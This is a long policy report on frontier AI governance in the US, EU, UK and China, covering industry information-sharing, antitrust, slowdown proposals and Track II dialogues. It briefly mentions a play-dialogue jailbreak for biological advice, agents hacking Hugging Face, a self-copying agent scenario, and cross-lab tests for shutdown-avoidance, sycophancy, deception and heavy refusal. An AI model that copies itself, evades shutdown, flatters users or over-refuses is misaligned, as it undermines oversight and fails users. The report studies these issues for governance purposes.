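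Developers had more access than most other participants, because the chairs held separate workshops with them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this gave large companies a privileged position. The Commission could answer that these companies would have to carry out the Code and knew best which measures were feasible. But developers also had an incentive to describe expensive measures as unfeasible, and few other participants could contradict them.

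Twenty-six companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the initial list. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

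In China, government departments write the binding rules, and technical committees with many company members write the standards that fill in the details. The main committee for AI security is TC260, whose working groups include engineers from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. By the end of March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 services.

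Under TC260's standard, the company needs a test bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The authorities can run their own tests before approving the registration.

Many of these questions concern political content, discrimination and privacy. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The rules also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. China has a compulsory step that the United States lacks, but it mostly tests for dangers other than frontier risks. The Asia Society finds that the Chinese government has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

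| | What the developer has to do | Who tests the model | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing, formally | CAISI, the NSA and other agencies, by agreement | The developer, with export controls as a threat |
| United Kingdom | Nothing | The AI Security Institute, by agreement | The developer |
| European Union | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report to the AI Office | The developer, often with outside evaluators | The developer, though the Commission can later have a model withdrawn |
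| China | Test and register services for the public | The company, then the authorities | The authorities, for services offered to the public |

### Do developers shape the rules that bind them?

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve its interests instead of the public's. In October 2025 Sacks, then still at the White House, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He argued that a large developer can afford to comply with safety rules that are too expensive for its smaller competitors. Other critics worry that developers use their access to weaken the rules. Both are possible, but showing that either has happened would require different evidence.

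Developers try to influence policy. In 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. Fifteen described companies influencing which questions governments discuss, and 13 described direct advocacy. The interviews record what experts have noticed, so they cannot establish how the rules would have looked without the companies' influence.

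Changes between versions of a rule are better evidence of how much influence developers have. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which became law a year later with Anthropic's support, contains neither requirement. In Europe, the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess to a list of optional ones. The first draft of China's 2023 rules on generative AI would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, but the final version only requires them to take effective measures to make it more so.

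In each case the rules moved in the direction developers wanted, but others were pushing that way too. Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. In China, ministries that promote industry helped issue the final rules. Developers' influence on the cut from 90 days to 30 in the US executive order is just as unclear, because Trump had his own reasons to avoid slowing American companies down.

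The unpublished framework is critics' best current example of an advantage for large companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft that most of their competitors had not seen. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. A company that knows the procedure can schedule its tests and launch around it, while a smaller one may discover at the last moment that officials want another month. Nolan (2026) reports that critics are similarly concerned that Washington may be deciding who gets a head start. The administration has said it is talking to many more companies than those three.

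The framework's contents fit the charge of capture less well. If the largest developers had designed the review to burden competitors, they would hardly have exempted open models, which compete with theirs and are often much cheaper. Anthropic's experience is also hard to reconcile with capture. The company worked with officials as they developed the June order's approach, but the government shut down Anthropic's two newest models ten days after Trump signed the order.

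That episode suggests that governments can also influence developers. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, perhaps one in which he or his family had invested. It gives no evidence that this has happened. But when officials have wide discretion and no published rules, developers have a strong reason to please them.

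Burns lost his post at CAISI because of his time at Anthropic, but most people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at frontier developers. A government that excludes everyone with ties to the industry will have to rely even more on what the companies choose to tell it. Stricter rules on shareholdings and on returning to the industry would address the conflict of interest with less loss of expertise.

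Publishing drafts would help with most of these complaints. The EU's process allowed developers to attend separate meetings, but its chairs published three drafts, so anyone could see that discrimination had moved to the list of optional risks and object. Nobody outside the consultation can compare drafts of the American framework.

### What Congress could make compulsory

Anthropic has asked for a law. Its chief executive argued in June, shortly before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein similarly concludes from the dispute that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should give it proper standards and a defined process.

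By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They would leave stronger state laws in force.

The bills differ in how much they would require. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors, sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", a clear criticism of an arrangement that leaves the main decision to the NSA director. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further and would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

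The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine models during training, when they are easier to change than a few weeks before launch. Developers would also be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. For example, if a company's agent broke into a stranger's network during a test, the company could not escape liability by showing that nobody intended it. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

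## What developers share and agree among themselves

A trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on a competitor's model too. No American law requires the developer that finds it to warn the others, and until 2025 the largest developers had no agreed way to do so. They now share some safety information through an industry body, and two of them have published tests of each other's models. In 2026 company leaders began to propose going much further by agreeing to slow the development of frontier models.

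### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as a group trying to break into a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at hacking or designing weapons.

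If testers at Microsoft get a model to give dangerous biological advice by disguising the request as dialogue in a play, they can send the prompt to the other members through the Forum. Engineers at those companies can then try it on their own models and fix any safeguard that fails. The agreement allows nine uses of shared information, including model evaluation, threat detection and safety research. A company may not use what it learns simply to make its product more attractive.

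No particular event triggers sharing among the Frontier Model Forum's members. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this system with incident reporting, in which a company has to notify a government after a defined event. It warns that companies will share less if telling a competitor about a problem also creates a duty to tell a regulator. This is a reasonable concern, and aviation authorities protect pilots who report their own mistakes for much the same reason. But the system allows all six companies to know about a serious flaw that no government has heard of, and it allows a member that finds an embarrassing flaw to keep it from the other five.

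Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They have also used their information-sharing agreement to build test data on questions that have both legitimate and harmful uses. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements, but it has not published the number of exchanges or an example of one member fixing a flaw because another had found it.

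The Forum's membership is a clearer weakness. It does not include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, any start-up, any company from outside the United States, or Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents hacked in July. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a group including Nvidia has proposed its own exchange for findings about threats from AI agents.

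### Sharing against distillation

The Forum took on a more political task on 6 April 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they would use it to share information about Chinese efforts to copy their models (FDD, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft*, 2026). Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of such efforts (Urwin, *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*, 2026).

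The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "adversarial distillation" for copying a model without permission. The Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* presents this as a safety problem because the copy may acquire the model's capabilities without its safeguards. The Forum's members also have a commercial reason to stop it.

A company that wants to distil a model can spread its requests over thousands of accounts, so that each looks like an ordinary customer. It can also divide them among several developers, so that none sees the whole campaign. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests that developers compare account details, network addresses, patterns of behaviour and "hashed" prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text. If two companies find the same code, they know they have received the same prompt without showing each other their customers' messages.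 But changing one word changes the code, so a careful copier can defeat this check.

Press reports in April described the sharing as under way. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026), for instance, says the three companies "are sharing information" to detect distillation. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, described more limited cooperation at a House subcommittee hearing on 4 June, for which he wrote *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). He said members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter ...". Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes this as evidence that competition law is holding developers back.

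Meserole also said that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between 4 and 6 months. Britain's AI Security Institute has measured a similar narrowing between closed and open-weight models in cyber skills, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Those measurements support the claim of a shrinking gap, but they don't show how much distillation contributed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters in November that distillation was one factor among several.

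The campaign makes it hard for the Forum to build ties with Chinese developers. A Chinese member would join discussions about how to catch its own staff or those of its domestic competitors. CNAS (2026) notes that the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill in April that would direct the government to identify, punish and deter adversarial distillation. Semafor reported that Chinese state media treated the developers' cooperation as a sign of American anxiety about China's progress.

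Jailbreaks are a better subject for American and Chinese developers to discuss. American developers can download a Chinese open-weight model, find a jailbreak and report it to the Chinese developer without revealing anything about their own models, provided the same jailbreak doesn't work on those too. The Chinese developer could then fix the flaw in its next version, although the old one would remain in circulation. An organisation outside both countries could pass on such reports more credibly than the Forum can.

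### How much competition law gets in the way

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others by weighing the harms and benefits to competition, and safety does not easily count as such a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' rule against competitive bidding, even though the engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work.

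Two developers that exchange a jailbreak take nothing away from their customers, so they run little legal risk. If they agree to delay their next models by three months, they restrict what customers can buy, and a court might find the agreement illegal without considering their reasons. The law therefore discourages a joint slowdown much more than it discourages ordinary safety work.

Developers disagree about how seriously competition law obstructs cooperation on safety. According to Just Security, company lawyers often block contact between researchers, and the government worsened the problem in late 2024 by withdrawing its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a plan, but the answer may take months. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company did not need an antitrust waiver to work with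 Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing law gives developers more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Competition law may well deter some useful exchanges, but companies that would rather keep their problems private can also use it as an excuse.

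In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to settle the question. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that share information about six kinds of risk, including help with weapons, loss of control and theft of models by countries such as China. It would also protect agreements to delay the training or release of a model, if the companies first send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. If sued, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons.

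Companies could begin a delay without the department's approval, though the department could ask a court to stop it. The notices would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers and smaller developers might not learn why several companies had postponed their models at the same time. This secrecy makes sense when a notice describes an unrepaired flaw, but the bill would keep every notice secret.

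Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress was still working on that bill in early December. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed an exemption, although many wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that kept competitors out.

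Guidance from the federal agencies would be quicker than a law, but it could not protect companies from private lawsuits. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state can instead let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. Courts generally accept such arrangements when a state has clearly adopted the policy and actively supervises the companies. California could therefore authorise cooperation between the developers based there, but it would need officials who understood what they were supervising.

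### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Both published their results on 27 August.

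Anthropic placed OpenAI's models in simulated situations in which they could flatter a user, help with a crime or act to avoid being shut down. It found o3 and o4-mini about as well aligned as its own models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help simulated users with harmful requests, including ones about drugs and weapons. Most of the models from both companies sometimes agreed too readily with users, even when a user seemed delusional.

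OpenAI tested the Claude models on conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false statements and deception. The models followed the developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, and so made fewer mistakes than OpenAI's models. A user might regard these refusals as honest or as useless. OpenAI would have had less reason to consider this trade-off if it had tested only its own models.

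The exercise showed that competitors can publish unflattering findings about each other without using the report to promote their own products. But both companies tested models that were already on sale, so the results came too late to affect whether to release them. Each company also chose its own tests, which it had developed mainly on its own models, so differences in scores could partly reflect the testers' familiarity with a model.

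Commercial rivalry soon caused friction between the two companies. In early August, before the results appeared, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. A similar exercise with a Chinese developer would be harder to arrange, because OpenAI and Anthropic both bar users in China from their services. Chinese companies therefore cannot openly test OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, although American companies can test most Chinese models without asking.

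### Project Glasswing

Developers also cooperate through Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use Claude Mythos to repair their software. Urwin names Apple, Nvidia, Google and Amazon Web Services among the partners, which were to share what they learned with the rest of the industry. Anthropic's competitors could therefore receive its most dangerous model.

None of the project's 150 partner organisations was Chinese. In Singapore, a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos, and Anthropic refused. From Anthropic's point of view this was a sensible precaution, because access would have allowed a Chinese institution to look for flaws in American systems and perhaps to distil the model.

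Chinese organisations still benefit when a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in software they use. But until they install the update, they are at greater risk, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one. Software that only Chinese companies make or use may get no attention. When a power station or hospital in China runs such software, the danger remains whether or not Anthropic trusts the Chinese government.

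Anthropic could reduce this danger without sharing the model by reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Security researchers routinely do this across borders. The main objection is a Chinese rule, in force since September 2021, that requires makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. American officials suspect that Chinese intelligence agencies use these reports to find targets. The objection is strong for software that American companies also use, but much weaker for a program that runs only in China.

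The distrust is mutual. According to Xiao, China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

### Chinese commitments and the missing direct line

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a safety pledge from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, which works closely with a think tank under the industry ministry. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test models with red teams, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier safety. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the pledge did not commit each company to setting a threshold at which it would stop development.

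In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more detailed framework. Much like the better Western frameworks, it sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings. Shanghai AI Lab is a state-backed research institution, so its framework shows that Chinese experts can write such a document but does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year, according to Concordia figures cited in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026), though some may test without reporting it. Chinese research on frontier safety is growing faster than disclosure by companies, with the monthly number of papers rising by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Xiao notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu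 (now called Z.ai), have both spoken publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment.

American and Chinese developers do not seem to have a standing channel for exchanging safety information directly. The closest thing to one was an American proposal. Before the September talks, US officials suggested asking developers in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks that use AI, according to a Reuters report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The texts the two governments published later that month do not mention the proposal.

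Developers learn from each other indirectly, through published research, open-weight models and meetings that other people organise. Xiao writes that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an open-source model from Z.ai helped contain them. Hugging Face could use the model without contacting anyone in Beijing. But an American engineer cannot learn from a downloaded model what a Chinese developer saw in its latest tests, and Xiao warns that researchers from the two countries have fewer and fewer opportunities to talk.

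The Center for American Progress suggests that the US and Chinese governments commit their countries to publishing research on alignment and control. This would require much less trust than a private channel between companies. It would also work if only one country did it, since Americans would be safer if Chinese developers adopted an American method for controlling models. However, developers would still have to withhold the parts of control research that describe exactly how a model could escape.

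### From an open letter to a plan for legislation

The discussion turned from sharing information to limiting speed on 28 July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The number of signatories later passed 1,300. They asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, but did not say how to slow it. Models already help to build their successors, and the signatories feared that this could accelerate development until nobody understood the resulting systems.

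OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. According to the Center for American Progress, both had also paused training of new models after the summer's hacking incidents, but largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. A developer can evidently pause on its own for a short time to fix a specific problem. Anthropic wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective" mechanism for any longer pause. That condition was reasonable, but it also allowed Anthropic to justify continuing until such a mechanism existed.

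In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for "voluntary slowdowns" until the industry had agreed on common safety standards. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay on restraining the most advanced systems. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly supported it, and Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down.

The three largest developers were discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting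 incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

Their model is FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Most American brokerage firms must belong to FINRA by law, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The developers' plan lacks these features. They wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. Without that oversight, a developer that dislikes the standards can stay out.

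In November Amodei asked for legislation. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. It also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Amodei sees the present as the most treacherous period in AI's development. Amodei nevertheless opposes a general pause.

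A less demanding agreement, the Dumfries House Principles, followed on 4 December. Its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The ten principles for "responsible development" grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes a commitment to a human-centred approach. Like many such pledges, the agreement attracted competitors partly because it does not commit any of them to delaying a model.

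### Why a voluntary slowdown is unstable

A small example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Three equally strong developers, Alpha, Beta and Gamma, each decide whether to slow down or race. The table gives Alpha's profit in each case, minus its expected cost from a serious AI accident.

| What the others do | Alpha slows down | Alpha races |
|---|---|---|
| Beta and Gamma slow down | 10 − 1 = 9 | 14 − 6 = 8 |
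| Beta slows down, Gamma races | 6 − 6 = 0 | 11 − 8 = 3 |
| Beta and Gamma race | 3 − 8 = −5 | 10 − 9 = 1 |

The expected harm from an accident rises most, from 1 to 6, when the first developer starts racing, because one dangerous model is enough to cause a disaster. The second and third developers to race each add less.

If all three slow down, each gets 9. Alpha could win customers by racing while the others slow down, but the extra danger would leave it with 8, so it has no reason to break the agreement. These numbers are based on accepting the developers' public statements as true. If being the only one to race brought a profit of 16 instead of 14, Alpha would get 10 and the agreement would fail even if all three had joined.

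Now suppose Gamma thinks an accident would harm it only half as much as the others believe. If everyone else slows down, Gamma expects 11 from racing and 9.5 from slowing down, so it races. Alpha then gets 0 if it slows down and 3 if it races. Beta faces the same choice, so all three end up racing, an outcome that Alpha and Beta each value at 1.

A binding contract between Alpha and Beta would not solve this. If both slowed down while Gamma raced, each would get 0, which is worse than the 1 they get when everybody races. An antitrust exemption would let them sign such a contract but would not give them a reason to.

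A government could change these payoffs by penalizing racing. A penalty of 2 would keep Gamma in the agreement as long as it expected the others to comply, because its payoff from racing would fall from 11 to 9. A penalty of 7 would make slowing down the best choice for all three companies whatever the others did. Liability could have a similar effect. If Gamma had to pay the full cost of an accident, it would prefer a joint slowdown, by 9 to 8. The government would also need inspectors, because a company will not slow down for long if it suspects that its competitors are training in secret.

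This works if Gamma is an American company, but Congress cannot fine a Chinese one. Bessent used that argument on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Thorbecke replies that the strongest pressure on American developers comes from one another. If so, a domestic law could still remove much of their reason to race.

The size of the American lead also matters. An outsider two years behind takes few customers and adds little danger at the frontier, so the leaders lose little by waiting. Meserole estimates the American lead at four to six months. One wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a third and three quarters of it if Chinese developers kept working at full speed. They might not catch up that fast, because they cannot distil a model that its developer has not released. But if the wait applied to every new generation, the lead could disappear after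 two or three.

This is probably why Amodei combines caution at home with support for restricting China's access to chips. With a longer lead, American companies would lose less by slowing down, but the restrictions also make China more suspicious of American safety proposals.

### The objections

David Sacks, now an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He had made the same charge against Anthropic a year earlier. Other officials have criticized the developers' request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask both for regulation and for permission to limit development jointly, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports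 the administration's view that the companies are trying to protect themselves from competitors. Critics outside the government agree, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

The suspicion is reasonable because a developer that already has the best model loses less from a slowdown than one trying to catch up, and companies allowed to delay their products together could find it easier to keep prices high. But Ferguson's contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, since a company that sincerely feared a race would want both a law that binds everyone and permission to cooperate until the law exists. The details of a proposal are a better test of motive. A private agreement whose members decide when it ends could protect a leading company from start-ups very well, while rules that apply only above a high level of capability, with outside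 inspectors and a fixed end date, would do little to protect it.

Chinese reactions have focused on who would write the rules. In late August, according to the Center for American Progress, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV set two conditions for talks on AI: the United States should distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and show that any rules also bind American companies. The account singled out Anthropic and asked why the US government did not first investigate its own developers and subject them to outside audits. The second condition is close to what Amodei proposed in November.

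A Chinese developer several months behind has another reason for doubt, because an equal slowdown would preserve the American lead. Chinese officials could still find a limited agreement attractive. The Center for American Progress suggests that Beijing probably worries less about its own developers than about an American developer rushing out a model it cannot control. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks each side's safety decisions will follow its self-interest. Without some view of what the other is doing, he writes, leaders in both countries "will understandably assume the worst". On his argument, the two sides would have to exchange test results well before any agreement on speed.

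Trump is a more immediate obstacle. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, he used social media to mock the campaign for a slowdown and dismiss fears about AI's threat to humanity as "a hoax". The developers who asked for a common limit need a government to enforce it, and theirs does not want to. It has some of the means to do so, since in June the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market with a single letter. But that letter affected only Anthropic, and its competitors kept selling their models.

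## Unofficial talks among experts (Track II)

American and Chinese AI developers have no direct channel for sharing safety information, but some of their staff meet at Track II dialogues. Private organisations have used such dialogues for decades to discuss subjects from nuclear disarmament to climate change. According to NPR, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit group, has worked on exchanges of this kind since the ping-pong diplomacy of 1972.

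### How a dialogue runs

Talks between two countries often have a convenor from each, so that neither delegation is just the other's guest. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), for example, came out of a dialogue on the digital economy that the committee runs with the China-U.S. Green Fund. The dialogue's eighth round took place in Beijing in late October 2025.

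An organization from a third country can also host the talks. *Managing Strategic Competition and Cooperation in the Asia-Pacific* (Kulkarni and Samudra, 2026) describes a meeting on regional security that the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network held in Kuala Lumpur in April 2026, with support from the Andrew Carnegie Foundation. Foundations are useful sponsors because a meeting that a government pays for is harder to present as unofficial. They also influence the agenda, because they pay for meetings on the risks that concern them, such as biological weapons. A risk that interests no foundation may not get a meeting.

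The convenors then choose the participants. The Kuala Lumpur meeting had 25, a typical number, because much larger groups tend to listen to speeches rather than discuss. For AI, the mix of participants matters more than the number. An engineer knows what a safety test can detect, while a former official knows which office would have to act on the result and what that office would never agree to. A dialogue with only one of these groups would repeat the expertise-authority gap.

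Participants agree on a rule about attribution before the talks begin. Many dialogues use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who else was there. NCAFP's *Forum on Asia Pacific-Security's Track II Dialogues* (2026) describes three conferences that the National Committee on American Foreign Policy held under this rule in May 2026, one of them between Americans and Chinese. The digital economy dialogue was off the record, but its convenors published the names of both delegations. Outsiders could therefore see who had agreed to the joint recommendations without learning what each person had argued.

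Discussion can easily stay too general. At a Track 1.5 meeting on Northeast Asian security in Singapore in September 2025, one participant asked, "What era are we living in?" (Ryan, 2025, *What Era Are We In?*). The question is fair, but it lets participants simply restate the views they arrived with.

A scenario exercise can reveal, before a real incident, that American and Chinese participants would interpret the same event differently. Suppose the organisers announce that an AI agent from one country has copied itself onto rented servers in the other. Twenty minutes later they add that the developer cannot shut it down, and then that a newspaper has the story. At each stage the participants say what their government would probably conclude, whom it would call and what it would refuse to disclose. The Americans might call this loss of control from the start, whereas the Chinese might treat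 it as an ordinary security breach until the developer had tried and failed to stop the agent. An alert that used either term could then mislead the government receiving it.

Some dialogues end with a joint text. Participants in the digital economy dialogue discussed semiconductors, AI, mobile networks and proposals for more communication between the two governments, and agreed on a set of recommendations. Participants from both countries have to accept everything in such a text, so the wording is usually cautious. Some convenors skip the joint text because negotiating it takes time and makes participants guarded.

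Afterwards, participants tell officials at home what they heard. An American may visit the National Security Council or write a memo, while a Chinese scholar at a state university may write an internal report, a common way for academics to reach the leadership. Officials are not required to read these memos or reports.

Governments also use the dialogues to test their own ideas. After China cut off military talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, American officials used Track II meetings to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told NPR that her side took the results back to formal channels and negotiated there. If the Chinese participants had rejected an idea, no American official would have had to withdraw a formal offer.

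### Permission from two governments

Participants speak for themselves, but they still need visas, and many need approval from their employer, which for a Chinese professor is usually the state. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets. That March the US Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had hosted one of the best-known meetings on AI safety a year earlier, to its export blacklist. Americans may still discuss published work with the academy's researchers, but cautious university lawyers might discourage it.

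Xiao writes that experts need to compare methods and disagree openly without worrying that attending could harm their institutions or make future travel harder. She recommends meeting virtually or in third countries, and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue. She thinks the technical experts already discuss many of the right subjects and that the main obstacles are political. She is deputy director of an institute that co-hosts one of these dialogues, so she has an interest in saying this, but the travel warnings and the blacklisting support her point.

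Chinese participants also need a sign that the subject is acceptable. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Kyle Chan said it mattered to have a "green light from the top in China", even if the official dialogue was limited at first, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Chan was arguing for official talks, but his point helps explain why unofficial talks tend to become easier once leaders have endorsed the topic. A Chinese scholar who discusses AI incidents after Xi has agreed to an incident channel takes less risk than one who raises the subject first.

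Participants who need their government's permission to attend may say only what it wants the other side to hear. Their remarks can still give the other side an early view of a position that officials have not yet announced, but they are not the independent expert judgement that Track II is supposed to provide. Americans are freer to contradict their government, so their remarks are a less reliable guide to what it will do.

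### The main dialogues on AI

Thorbecke writes that Chinese and Western groups have held "a dozen such discussions" since 2023. The figure probably comes from Concordia AI, whose annual report on AI safety in China she cites elsewhere in the column. Concordia AI announced that report in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, on 14 July 2026. There have been more meetings than the twelve Thorbecke's wording suggests. The groups described below account for about a dozen by themselves, and Samm Sacks attended several Track II discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 alone. The number makes more sense as a count of separate series, some of which have met many times. It also covers more than frontier safety. Between 2022 and the spring of 2024, China and Western countries held eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI, and only two concentrated on frontier AI.

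The series of talks between Brookings and Tsinghua CISS, one of the oldest, began in 2019 with AI in national security. In December 2020 two of its leading figures, the retired American general John Allen and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, published a joint essay urging their governments to discuss limits on AI-enabled weapons. The group has also worked on a glossary of AI terms. In 2026 Brookings published a report on a common understanding of the risks from non-state actors. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) counts that report as progress.

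Ryan Hass of Brookings, who has taken part in the dialogue for seven years, describes progress as "very jagged". He said in a Brookings podcast that some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then the talks suddenly become more productive. His colleague David Edelman was struck to hear Chinese participants say that the technology was moving faster than their government could keep up with. American officials have complained of this for years, but it is more delicate for a Chinese expert to admit it.

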